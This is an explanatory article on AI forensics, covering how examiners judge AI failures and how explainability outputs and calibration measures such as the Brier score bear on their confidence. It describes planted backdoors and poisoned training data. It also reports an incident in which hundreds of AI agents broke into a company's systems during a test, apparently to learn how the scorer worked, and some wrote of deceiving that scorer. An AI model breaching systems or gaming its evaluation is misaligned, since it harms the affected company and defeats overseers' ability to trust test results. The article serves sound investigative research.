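# Explainability outputs and confidence in forensic conclusions about AI systems

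## Forensic conclusions about AI systems and the explanations used to support them

AI forensics is the investigation of an AI system after it has failed, caused harm or broken a rule. An investigator tries to establish what the system did, why, and what in its design, training data or surroundings caused the behaviour. The term also often refers to the use of AI as a tool in ordinary forensic work, such as sorting seized files or recovering evidence, but here it means the investigation of AI systems themselves.

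A forensic conclusion about an AI system is a finding, made after an incident and open to challenge, about what the system did, why it did it, or what in its development caused the behaviour. Most current AI systems are models that learned their behaviour from data, so the examiner, the person who draws the conclusion, has no programmer-written rule to look up. Examiners therefore use explainability methods, whose outputs (scores, heat maps, ranked lists of training examples or text) are meant to show why a model behaved as it did. These outputs may make a conclusion more accurate, or they may make the examiner more confident without improving accuracy. Few studies have tested examiners directly to find out which happens.

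### How the field took shape

Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, offered what they called the first working definition of AI forensics. They treated it as a branch of digital forensics that covers the scientific and legal tools and procedures for gathering, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in AI systems. Investigators would try to establish what sequence of events led to the failure, whether somebody acted maliciously, who is responsible, and whether anyone could have prevented it. The evidence might be in the training process and its data, the hardware and software that host the system, the application around it, or the model itself.

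Baggili and Behzadan also wanted the findings to stand up in court. They referred to the Daubert guidelines, which United States courts use to judge scientific evidence. The criteria include whether a procedure has been tested, has a known error rate, has been published and peer reviewed, and is generally accepted by the relevant scientists. They treated explainability mainly as an unsolved problem. A sound explanation of why a model failed may require an accurate account of how it reached its decision, and they thought research was far from providing one.

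A year later, Schneider and Breitinger (2020), in *Towards AI Forensics*, reduced the matter to two questions, whether the AI system caused the incident and why. They studied systems deliberately made malicious, using the hypothetical case of a drone that drops its parcel when its camera detects a certain kind of target instead of a landing pad. To simulate this, they trained 30 image-recognition networks in each of three ways. The first group learned from honest data. For the second, the attacker's images replaced the legitimate images for the "drop" action, and for the third, the attacker's images were added to the legitimate ones.

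Overall error was 44% in all three groups, so a general accuracy check would have found nothing. Replacement was still easy to detect, because error on the legitimate "drop" images rose from 40% to 99%. With addition, that error was 42%, and to find the change the researchers had to search for images that wrongly triggered the action and compare which neurons responded to them. These changes are an early example of planted defects, faults that researchers put into a model on purpose so that they know the right answer. Nobody outside the team tried to tell the networks apart, so the case is evidence about what a method can detect, but not about how well an examiner would judge with it.

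The most developed proposal so far is Dehghantanha and Homayoun's *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026). They divide an investigation into collection, preservation, analysis and reporting, and argue that what an examiner can do in each phase depends first on what the examiner can access. In their hypothetical example, an AI financial adviser begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and three parties investigate the incident and reach different findings.

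| Access | What the examiner holds | Typical examiner | Finding about the financial assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's weights, its training data and the process that produced it | The developer | A link to poisoned training examples; high confidence |
| Grey-box | Logs, prompts, retrieved documents and records of actions, without the model itself | A firm that deploys another company's model | The suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour; medium confidence |
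| Black-box | Inputs, outputs and timing | An outside regulator | The harmful pattern exists, its source remains open; low confidence |

Schneider and Breitinger had used these terms differently. Their grey-box examiner had a compiled model and could watch its memory while it ran, which gave an imperfect view of its internals. For Dehghantanha and Homayoun, a grey-box examiner can see everything around the model but nothing inside it. Their 2026 usage fits present conditions better, because many organisations now run models that they rent and cannot inspect internally.

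More troublingly, the confidence grades depend on access, so examiners who can see more of a system may claim more confidence. This is partly reasonable, but greater access does not guarantee accurate conclusions. The developer in the illustration reaches "high confidence" through training-data attribution, a technique that estimates which training examples produced a behaviour. Yet the same paper warns that examiners should treat such internal techniques as indicators, not proof of cause, because in large models they are often approximate, sensitive to assumptions and hard for others to reproduce. Dehghantanha and Homayoun present their workflow as an initial framework that nobody has yet evaluated on a body of real investigations. *FALC* (2026), a research agenda for the same field, criticises explainability methods more directly, stating that nobody has evaluated them for their forensic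 value, that most of them need valid input data an investigation may not have, and that the uncertainty of their results is unquantified, which makes them difficult to defend in court. They therefore lack a known error rate, which is one of the factors in the Daubert guidelines.

### What an examiner may want to conclude

In an invented case, a group of hospitals uses a model to find fractures on X-ray images. The model does well in testing, then misses several fractures at a newly added clinic. One of the older hospitals, a trauma centre, prints a small tag in the corner of each image, and its patients have more fractures than most. An examiner suspects that the model learned to rely on the tag instead of the bone.

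Several different claims can come out of such an inquiry, and different evidence would settle each:

- The model relied on a certain feature. Here the claim is that the tag affected the answer. The examiner can test it by removing the tag, leaving the bone as it is, and seeing whether the answer changes.
- The model learned a behaviour from certain data. The examiner may hold that the trauma centre's images taught the model to use the tag. A direct test would train the model again without those images, which for a large model is rarely affordable.
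- The model has a hidden behaviour, one that ordinary testing does not bring out. Somebody might have trained the X-ray model to report "no fracture" whenever a particular mark appears. The examiner has to find the mark, and a failure to find one does not prove that none exists.
- The system acted for a certain reason. This claim hardly makes sense for an X-ray classifier, but it is often the main question about an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a series of actions by itself. No single experiment settles it.

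Evidence that one claim about a model is true does not establish that a related claim is also true. An examiner who shows that the tag affects the model's answers has not shown where the model learned to rely on it. The model may have learned this from another hospital's images.

### The outputs

SHAP values divide a model's prediction among the features of the input. Each feature's value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features can be added. For the X-ray model, a large value for the corner of the image would suggest that the tag influenced the prediction.

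A saliency map is a heat map laid over the input. It marks the parts that, according to some method, most affect the model's output, and different methods can mark different parts. The examiner would look for a bright patch on the tag and a dark one on the bone.

An attention map shows the weights that a transformer, the type of model behind most current language systems, uses to combine information from the parts of its input. Because this is only one step of the model's computation, the map does not establish whether a part with a large weight also decided the answer.

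An influence score estimates how the model's behaviour would differ if a given training example had been left out. The examiner typically receives a list of the examples with the highest scores. If images from the trauma centre fill the top of that list, the examiner will suspect that they contributed to the behaviour under investigation.

Reading a model's internals means looking for patterns of activity that correspond to something a person can name, such as "a tag is present". Finding such a pattern can show that the model carries this information, but showing that the model uses it takes a further step.

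Language models can also produce text about their own behaviour. The most important kind for an examiner is the chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts or answers. It reads like testimony, so it is convenient to use but easy to trust too much.

All these outputs can fall short in faithfulness, the degree to which an output reflects what drives the model. They also require access to the system. In their drone case, Schneider and Breitinger found the standard methods of limited help. SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one) treat the system as a closed box, so they do not use partial information about its interior. Grad-CAM, which produces saliency maps, requires gradients (a record of how the output responds to small internal changes), which the grey-box examiner in their case could not obtain.

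### A real inquiry into motive

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test. The most detailed outside account of their reasons is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another research organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They concluded that the attack, which involved roughly 700 agents, "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, and less by a wish to steal the answers.

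The evidence was almost entirely text. OpenAI supplied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions with the raw chains of thought. METR had an AI model tag the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model tagged 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. At least 86 agents therefore received both tags, so the tags alone barely separate the two explanations. The word "primarily" depends on a further classification, in which the model chose one main motive for each agent. It chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. METR considered these two motives often ambiguous, since an agent could want another's transcript for what it revealed about the scoring.

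Other facts support the conclusion. Many agents were very confident that their task had no legitimate solution, so they had little reason to look for one. Many also wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, and a search for attempts to tamper with the chain of thought found none. This is a reason to think the notes are candid, but it does not establish that the reasons in them produced the actions.

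METR recorded considerable doubts. The investigators did not have time to inspect the motive tags carefully. They had delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. These analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, such as inventing differences between two sets of transcripts, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified records of actions, although all the falsified records that the investigators found were small and obvious tests. The main model in the incident was not available to query, so nobody could change its circumstances and test whether the supposed motive still predicted its behavior.

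METR therefore said it was less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones, and thought that human readers with enough time would have produced better calibrated accounts. Its finding about motive is a plausible reading of a very large written record, but it has no error rate. The agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, although METR counts this among the questions for a full inquiry, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

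### Judging a model and judging its answer

Research on explanations often mixes two questions: whether a claim about the model is true (for example, that it uses a tag in the image) and whether the model's answer in a given case is right (for example, that a patient has a fracture).

A model's answers can be correct even when an examiner is wrong about how it produces them. Suppose that 80 of every 100 patients at the trauma centre have a fracture, and that the model reports a fracture whenever the tag is present. A doctor who accepts every answer there will be right 80 times in 100, but an examiner who takes this record as a sign that the model bases its answers on the bone will be wrong. Conversely, a model that does base its answers on the bone can miss a hairline break, and the miss is no evidence that it was relying on the tag.

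In most user studies, participants see a case, the model's prediction and perhaps an explanation, then decide whether to accept the prediction. These studies provide only indirect evidence about forensic conclusions, which are claims about the model itself. A radiologist in such a study can catch a mistake by looking at the bone, without understanding the model, so a better score need not mean a better understanding of it. Harmful effects probably carry over more readily to forensic work. If an explanation leads people to accept predictions they would otherwise have doubted, it might affect their judgment of claims about the model in the same way, but only a study that tests those judgments can confirm this.

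### Felt and earned confidence

An examiner who writes that the model "very probably" used the tag is reporting how sure they feel. That feeling may come from the evidence, or from a vivid picture, a precise-looking number or fluent text. Confidence is justified when it is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the conclusions an examiner holds with 90% confidence are true. One incident is not enough to check calibration, because its conclusion is either true or false and often nobody learns which. Checking it takes many cases with known answers, which is why planted defects matter so much to this subject.

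Persuasion is a change in belief or confidence that an output causes whether or not the claim it supports is true. Suppose the examiner is 60% sure that the model reads the tag, then becomes 90% sure after seeing a heat map with a bright patch on the tag. If the same method would highlight the tag just as often for models that ignore it, the map provided no information about whether this model reads the tag, and the 30-point increase is unjustified even if the model does read it.

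## How to measure whether confidence is earned

Suppose researchers prepare 100 models and plant a defect in 50 of them. An examiner who knows that half are defective studies each model, gives a verdict ("defective" or "sound") and states a confidence in it, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. The researchers can then compare the stated confidence with how often the verdicts were correct.

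### Accuracy, mean confidence and calibration

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, and mean confidence is the average of the stated percentages. An examiner who gets 60 of 100 verdicts right but states 80% confidence on average is overconfident by 20 percentage points, the difference between mean confidence and accuracy.

An examiner's mean confidence can match their overall accuracy even when they are poorly calibrated. Suppose an examiner gives 50 verdicts at 90% confidence and 50 at 50%, and gets 35 right in each group. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%, yet the examiner was overconfident by 20 percentage points in the first group and underconfident by 20 in the second. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) therefore requires the stated probability to match the observed frequency at every level. Researchers usually check this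 with a reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against stated probability. If the examiner is well calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal.

These diagrams can mislead because their shape can depend on how the researcher groups the verdicts. When people may state any percentage, few verdicts share the same one, so the researcher has to group them into bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted one summer of rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and the three diagrams differed drastically. Their method derives the bins from the data, assuming that the event does not become rarer as the stated probability rises. Forensic studies are likely to have few verdicts, and without such a rule a researcher could choose bins that make an output look better than it is.

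Well-calibrated probabilities can also be useless. If half the models are defective, an examiner who gives every model a 50% chance of being defective is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing about any of them. This examiner lacks discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities of a defect to defective models than to sound ones. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) likewise notes that a forecaster who always gives the overall frequency of an outcome is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

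### The Brier score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes account of both calibration and discrimination. The researcher first turns each verdict into a probability that the model is defective. "Defective" at 60% confidence becomes 0.6, and "sound" at 60% becomes 0.4. The score is then the average squared distance from the truth:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

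Here N is the number of models, p is the stated probability of a defect, and y is 1 if the model is defective and 0 if it is sound. Lower scores are better. A perfect examiner scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Siegert (2013) explains in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* that the Brier score is strictly proper, which means that examiners get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. Suppose an examiner believes that a verdict has a 60% chance of being right. Writing 60% gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Writing 80% gives 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28, which is worse because lower scores are better. Accuracy lacks this property because it depends only on which side of 50% the probability falls. A study that reports accuracy alone therefore does not distinguish a verdict at 51% from one at 99%.

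Siegert also sets out the split that Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate the parts, the researcher groups the models by the probability that the examiner stated.

- Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual share of defective models in each group. Forecasters call it "reliability", which is confusing because a low value is good.
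- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's actual share of defective models and the overall share. It is large when the examiner's probabilities pick out groups with very different defect rates, so it represents discrimination within the score.
- Uncertainty is the overall share of defective models multiplied by the share of sound ones. Here it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, whatever the examiner does.

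*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) restates the algebra in two steps. First, the Brier score equals the calibration error plus the variation in outcomes within the groups. Second, the variation within the groups equals the total variation (uncertainty) minus the variation between the groups (resolution).

### One examiner and three outputs

Without an explainability output, the examiner gets 60 verdicts right and states 60% confidence in each. The researchers then repeat the exercise with three different outputs. In every row of the table, the examiner makes as many mistakes on defective models as on sound ones, and uncertainty is 0.25.

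| | Right verdicts | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No output | 60 | 60% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Output A | 60 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Output B | 75 | 75% | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| Output C | 60 | 75% for 40 verdicts, 50% for 60 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.225 |

Output A raises the examiner's stated probability from 60% to 80%, but the examiner is right exactly as often as before, so the whole change in the score is calibration error. The resulting 0.28 is worse than the 0.25 earned by saying 50% every time. The verdicts still contain some information, but anyone who takes the stated probabilities at face value would do better without them. Siegert shows that, in general, a set of probabilities is useful only if its resolution exceeds its calibration error.

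With output B, the examiner gets 15 more verdicts right and confidence also rises by 15 points, so the added confidence is earned. A study that measured only confidence would show a larger effect for output A, at 20 points, and might lead readers to conclude that A is the better tool.

Output C makes the examiner's confidence more informative without improving accuracy. The examiner now gives 40 verdicts at 75%, of which 30 are right, and 60 verdicts at 50%, of which 30 are right. Mean confidence is still 60%, so a researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that C had no effect. But the examiner can now report the 40 stronger findings and leave the other 60 cases open, which may matter a great deal when a finding can lead to a lawsuit.

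An effect like that of C can easily arise by chance in a study with few verdicts, because some confidence levels will happen to look more accurate than others. Siegert simulated 100 sets of 250 forecasts from a system with known properties, and the usual estimates of calibration error and resolution were both about a tenth too high on average. A correction removed most of the excess but sometimes gave impossible values, such as a negative resolution.

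### Sensitivity and response bias

An output may also make examiners more suspicious of every model, including sound ones. Signal detection theory separates this shift from a real gain in skill by using two rates. The hit rate is the share of defective models that the examiner calls defective, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound models that the examiner calls defective.

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two rates once both are on the scale of the normal bell curve:

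d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With no output, the examiner's hit rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 40%, which gives a d′ of about 0.51. With output B, the rates are 75% and 25%, and d′ rises to about 1.35.

Response bias is the tendency to favour one verdict over the other. Suppose that a vivid heat map makes the examiner suspicious, so that the hit rate rises to 80% and the false-alarm rate to 63%. The d′ is still about 0.51, and accuracy has fallen slightly. But in a study of only defective models, the examiner would seem to have improved from finding 60% of the faults to finding 80%. Researchers can notice the difference only if the set includes sound models. The formula assumes that the evidence varies in the same bell-shaped way for defective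 and sound models. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, regard this assumption as more or less acceptable for judgments of this kind.

### Whether a person knows which verdicts to trust

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right verdicts from their wrong ones. Fleming and Lau distinguish it from metacognitive bias, a general tendency to state high or low confidence. They imagine somebody who gets 60% of quiz questions right, and who states 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one. This person is badly overconfident, but anybody who knew the pattern could pick out the wrong answers. Output A raises the examiner's confidence in right and wrong verdicts alike, so the added confidence doesn't help anybody tell them apart.

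A researcher can measure metacognitive sensitivity by comparing how often an examiner has high confidence in right verdicts and in wrong ones. With Output C, the examiner states 75% confidence for 30 of the 60 right verdicts and 10 of the 40 wrong ones, or 50% against 25%. The usual summary is the area under a curve that plots these two shares against each other at every possible cut-off for "high" confidence. An area of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which verdicts are right, and 1 means that it separates right from wrong perfectly. For Output C the area is 0.625, which means that a randomly chosen right verdict would have higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 62.5% of the time, counting ties as half. In the other three conditions the area is 0.5, because the examiner states the same confidence in every verdict. Output B therefore makes the examiner better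 at judging models but, unlike Output C, no better at judging which of their own verdicts are right.

Fleming and Lau apply the Brier score to this second kind of judgment, with "right" and "wrong" as the outcomes instead of "defective" and "sound". The total score for each output stays the same, but its parts change. Uncertainty now depends on the examiner's accuracy and falls from 0.24 to 0.1875 with Output B. Resolution is 0.015 for C and zero for everything else, including B, which had the highest resolution in the table. A researcher who reports resolution has to specify which outcomes were used, or readers may conclude that Output B had no value even though it raised accuracy by 15 points.

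People find it easier to tell their right answers from their wrong ones when the task is easier, so an output that simplifies the task could raise the area under the curve without improving the examiner's self-knowledge. A measure called meta-d′ helps to correct for this. It is the sensitivity that an ideal judge of their own performance would need to produce the person's confidence ratings. Dividing it by the person's actual d′ gives an efficiency. A ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the verdicts was lost when the person stated their confidence. Psychologists have used the measure beyond simple perception, and *Contested science* applied it to people interpreting evidence, which is closer to an examiner's work.

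*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 such measures on six existing datasets, in which people made two-way choices and rated their confidence hundreds or thousands of times. The five unadjusted measures all rose strongly as the task became easier. The ratio versions depended on difficulty much less, though they tended to overcorrect slightly, and no measure had every desirable property. Estimates from two halves of the same person's trials agreed poorly with 50 trials and well with 100, but few examiners will ever judge 100 incidents. For forensic work, the Brier score and simple counts such as those for Output C may therefore often be all that a researcher can use.

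### How much weight an output deserves

The likelihood ratio measures how far a single output should move an examiner's belief in a claim about one case. It is the probability of seeing the output if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose a method flags 80% of defective models and 50% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio for a flag is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. By Bayes' rule, the examiner multiplies the prior odds that a model is defective by this ratio. Even odds become 1.6 to 1, a probability of 1.6 / 2.6, or about 62%. Counting gives the same result. Among 100 models, half of them defective, the method flags 40 of the 50 defective models and 25 of the 50 sound ones, so 40 of the 65 flagged models, or about 62%, are defective.

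The absence of a flag is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, which lowers a 50% probability to about 29%. An examiner who stated 62% after a flag and 29% without one would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.225. An examiner who treated every flag as proof and ignored its absence would score much worse with the same tool.

The weight a method deserves depends on its false-alarm rate as much as its hit rate. Most people would probably give too much weight to a method that catches 80% of defects, because the hit rate sounds strong. If the method also flagged 80% of sound models, the ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate would be 1, and the examiner's belief should not change. In the X-ray case, the heat map raised the examiner's confidence from 60% to 90%, or from odds of 1.5 to odds of 9. To justify that sixfold increase, the map would have to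 highlight the tag six times as often in models that use it as in models that ignore it.

The starting probability also matters. If only one model in 100 had the defect, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 1.6 would raise the probability from 1% to about 1.6%. The examiner should therefore ask how likely the defect was before anyone looked at the output. An incident will usually have raised that probability already.

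When two methods both flag a model, multiplying 1.6 by 1.6 is correct only if their flags are independent, both among the defective models and among the sound ones. SHAP values and a saliency map for the same prediction could easily pick up the same misleading pattern. The ratio also depends on the kind of defect, so one measured on large, obvious planted defects may be too high for the subtler faults in a real system. Most explainability methods still lack a known error rate, so an examiner will usually have neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate.

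### What an explanation could add and what it does add

If an output fails to help, the fault may lie with the output, with its readers or with the task. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a way to find out which. They value an explanation by how much it improves decisions on a particular task. The task needs an unknown fact (such as whether a model is defective), a set of possible decisions, and a score for each decision under each state of the world. Their benchmark is an ideal reader who knows how often each piece of information accompanies each state, updates by Bayes' rule and always chooses the best decision. They then define three quantities:

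- The theoretic value is the ideal reader's expected score with all the information about the case, minus the best score available from the base rate alone. No reader with the same information can do better than this ideal.
- The human-complementary value is the part that people's unaided decisions leave unused. Researchers collect those decisions, work out the best score that the ideal reader could get from them alone, and subtract it from the score with full information.
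- The behavioural value is the measured effect on people, meaning the average score of those who receive the explanation minus the average score of those who do not, with chance deciding who receives it.

Suppose an ideal reader of the 100 models' files could get 90 verdicts right. Using the base rate alone gets 50 right, so the theoretic value is 40 percentage points of accuracy. Unaided examiners get 60 right, so the complementary value is 30 points. Output B has a behavioural value of 15 points, half the complementary value.

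The theoretic value does not depend on the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that if a method computes its explanation from the input and the model's prediction, an ideal reader who already has both gains nothing from it, because the explanation only rearranges that information. It helps real people because they cannot extract everything themselves, and a heat map may save them some of the work. A sensible first step is to check whether the task leaves any room for improvement.

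This proof applies only partly to forensic claims, because it covers explanations that the input and the prediction fully determine. When the claim is about the model itself, two models may give the same answer to the same image while their internal activity differs, and an explainability output that reflects the difference is new evidence. Such an output could help even an ideal reader who, like a regulator, sees only inputs and answers. It is redundant in principle for a developer who holds the weights, since an ideal reader could compute it from them.

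Guo and colleagues applied the framework to two earlier experiments and one of their own. In one of the earlier experiments, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Without help, they did poorly, and their decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value. Heat maps of important words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and similar example reviews raised it by 8. Heat maps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7, and the uncertainty ranges of the three effects overlapped. A random map is a placebo explanation, an output that looks like an explanation but carries no information about the case. Most of the apparent benefit of the real maps may therefore have been unrelated to which words they marked. The behavioural value includes every effect of showing people an explanation, so comparing people who see one with people who don't cannot isolate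 the effect of its content.

The other earlier experiment asked people whether product reviews were positive or negative. Four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. According to the analysis, this was because the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already captured. The researchers could have anticipated this by running a pilot without explanations.

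Only the third application involved a claim about a model. Guo and colleagues trained one language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones, then asked a judge which kind of model had produced a given text. The judge also received up to five "features", patterns in a model's internal activity that a tool called a sparse autoencoder had extracted and another model had described in words. One feature did not improve the judge's accuracy, and five improved it by 4 points. Three features would have given an ideal reader nearly all the available value, so the judge had most of the useful information but failed to use it. The judge was a language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for human examiners, so the result is only weak evidence of how people would perform.

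In all three cases, readers chose between two answers and were scored on accuracy. On that measure, Outputs A and C in the 100-model example both have a behavioural value of zero. With the Brier score, counting a lower score as a gain, A has a value of −0.04, B of +0.0525 and C of +0.015. The framework lets researchers ask for probabilities and apply any proper score, but the published applications contain no evidence on whether explanations improve calibration.

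The complementary value can also guide the design of an explanation. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), 421 people online estimated house prices, then revised their estimates after seeing a model's prediction. With the model that had more to add, the prediction alone reduced the average error by 5.96 percentage points. Adding SHAP values brought no measurable further improvement, with a reduction of 5.88 points. When the display also highlighted the features from which the model drew information that people tended to miss, the reduction was measurably larger, at 6.94 points. However, the researchers had disguised two features so that people could not easily use them, which guaranteed that the model had something to contribute, and participants were judging house prices, not the model.

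### Why trust and satisfaction ratings do not measure this

Many studies of explanations ask participants how much they trust a system or how satisfied they are with an explanation. These ratings cannot be used to measure accuracy, calibration or discrimination, because they contain no verdict to mark as right or wrong. They also cannot be used to calculate any of the three values, since each is a difference in how well somebody decides. The rating scale is also a problem. Fleming and Lau observe that a confidence rating of "4" means little outside its experiment, whereas a probability of 70% can be compared with how often the person is right.

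Asking for only one rating, at the end, makes it harder to tell whether confidence is earned. Fleming and Lau discuss studies in which people rate their own memory from 1 to 10 and then take a test. Someone whose rating is too high may be reluctant to admit a weakness or may be unaware of it, and a single rating cannot distinguish the two. Similarly, a high trust rating may come from someone who trusts every tool or from someone who noticed that this one was usually right.

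In the 100-model example, an examiner with Output A finishes 80% sure of every verdict, while one with Output C is left guessing on 60 of the models. The examiner might well rate A as more satisfying, although it is the only one of the three outputs that made the stated probabilities worse. Satisfaction ratings may help predict which tools examiners will choose, so a high rating for a tool like A should worry anyone who relies on the findings.

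## What SHAP values, attention maps and influence scores can show about a model

Every explainability output comes from a definite calculation, and the calculation limits what the output can show about a model, however skilled the reader.

An examiner who says that the tag "matters" in the X-ray case could mean several different things. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate them by what would make a feature irrelevant:

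- Statistical relevance. The tag is irrelevant if its presence carries no information about whether the patient has a fracture, or none beyond what the rest of the image already carries.
- Predictive relevance. The tag is irrelevant if the best model anyone could train without it would do as well as the best model trained with it.
- Functional relevance. The tag is irrelevant if changing it never changes this model's output.
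- Causal relevance. The tag is irrelevant if changing it would not change whether the patient has a fracture.

The tag is statistically relevant because patients at the trauma centre have more fractures than most patients, although adding a tag to an image does not cause a fracture. The claim that the model relied on the tag is about functional relevance, which concerns how a particular model uses its input. Evidence of statistical relevance shows only that a model could have used the tag to improve its predictions. Raskutti and colleagues warn against substituting one method for another, or ranking methods, unless they target the same kind of relevance.

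### SHAP values

An examiner computes SHAP values from a single input, a model they can query as often as necessary, and a rule for filling in missing features. The result is one number for each feature.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the idea from game theory, where the Shapley value divides the winnings of a team among its players. For feature i it is:

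φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of features that leaves out feature i, including the empty group. Here n is the number of features, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The first bracket is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in the model's output when i is added to S.

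Suppose the X-ray model gives these probabilities of a fracture for one image:

| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Bone alone | 0.4 |
| Tag alone | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.8 |

Two features can be added in two orders. Adding the tag first raises the output from 0.2 to 0.7, a gain of 0.5. Adding it second raises the output from 0.4 to 0.8, a gain of 0.4. The tag's SHAP value is the average of these gains, 0.45. The bone adds 0.2 when it comes first and 0.1 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.6, the difference between the output with both features and the output with neither.

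Lundberg and Lee call this last property local accuracy. They also require that a missing feature receives a value of zero, and that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's value does not fall. They prove that only one way of dividing the prediction meets all three requirements. The theorem applies only after somebody has decided what the model's output is when a feature is "missing", so it doesn't prove that the numbers are the correct ones. An X-ray model takes a whole image as input, for example, so an examiner who treats one corner as missing has to choose what to put there.

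The number of feature groups doubles with each added feature, so an exact calculation for 20 features requires more than a million model outputs. Software therefore usually estimates SHAP values from a sample of groups, which adds random error.

### How the baseline changes the answer

The baseline is whatever replaces the missing features. Suppose the table's baseline was an untagged image of an unbroken bone. Then 0.4 is the model's output for an untagged image of a broken bone. If the model reports a fracture only when its output is above 0.5, it misses this fracture, as happened at the new clinic.

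An examiner will want to explain the missed fracture itself. With the same baseline, the corner is empty in both images, so the tag receives exactly zero and the bone receives 0.2. If the examiner instead chooses a tagged image of an unbroken bone as the baseline, the starting output is 0.7. The absence of the tag then receives −0.45 and the broken bone +0.15, which together account for the fall from 0.7 to 0.4.

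Both calculations are correct. The first compares the missed patient with a healthy patient at the clinic, and the second with a healthy patient at the trauma centre. Only the second shows that the model depends on the tag. An examiner who tried several baselines and reported one could therefore make the tag look decisive or harmless, so a reader of the report should ask whether the examiner chose the baseline before seeing the values.

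Text has the same difficulty because words have no obvious neutral substitute. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) analyzes the film review "plot is fun but confusing", which a language model classed as negative. With randomly drawn substitutes, "confusing" and "fun" always ranked as the most influential words. The ranks of "plot" and "but" were misleading in most cases, judged against the ranking the paper treats as faithful, and drawing more samples did not fix this.

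### Correlated features

Features in real data tend to be correlated, and SHAP methods deal with this in two ways. The interventional (or marginal) method fills in missing features with values from other cases, as if the features were independent. The conditional method fills them in with values that usually accompany the features that are present.

The two can disagree about whether a model used a feature at all. Imagine a sound X-ray model that looks only at the bone and outputs 1 for a fracture and 0 otherwise. Half of the images have a tag, and fractures appear in 80% of the tagged images and 20% of the untagged ones. The average output is 0.5. An examiner now explains a tagged image of a broken bone:

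| | Tag alone | Bone alone | Tag's SHAP value | Bone's SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The conditional output for "tag alone" is 0.8 because most tagged images show a fracture. The tag therefore receives an attribution of 0.15 even though the model does not use it. An examiner who treated that number as evidence of reliance would wrongly fault the model for using the tag.

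Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional expectations, then suggested assuming that features are independent to make the values easier to compute. Software that follows this suggestion produces interventional values, so "SHAP values" may mean different things in different reports. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), researchers once treated the interventional version as a convenient approximation, but since 2020 some have argued that it may be the better choice because it always assigns zero to a feature the model does not use. The paper mainly uses the conditional version because the interventional one feeds the model combinations of features that could never occur.

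The interventional version is better suited to the claim that a model relied on a feature. But a SHAP value of zero doesn't prove that the model ignored the feature. If a tag raises the output by 0.3 when it is added first and lowers it by 0.3 when it is added second, its SHAP value is zero even though it changes the output both times.

### A biased model with innocent SHAP values

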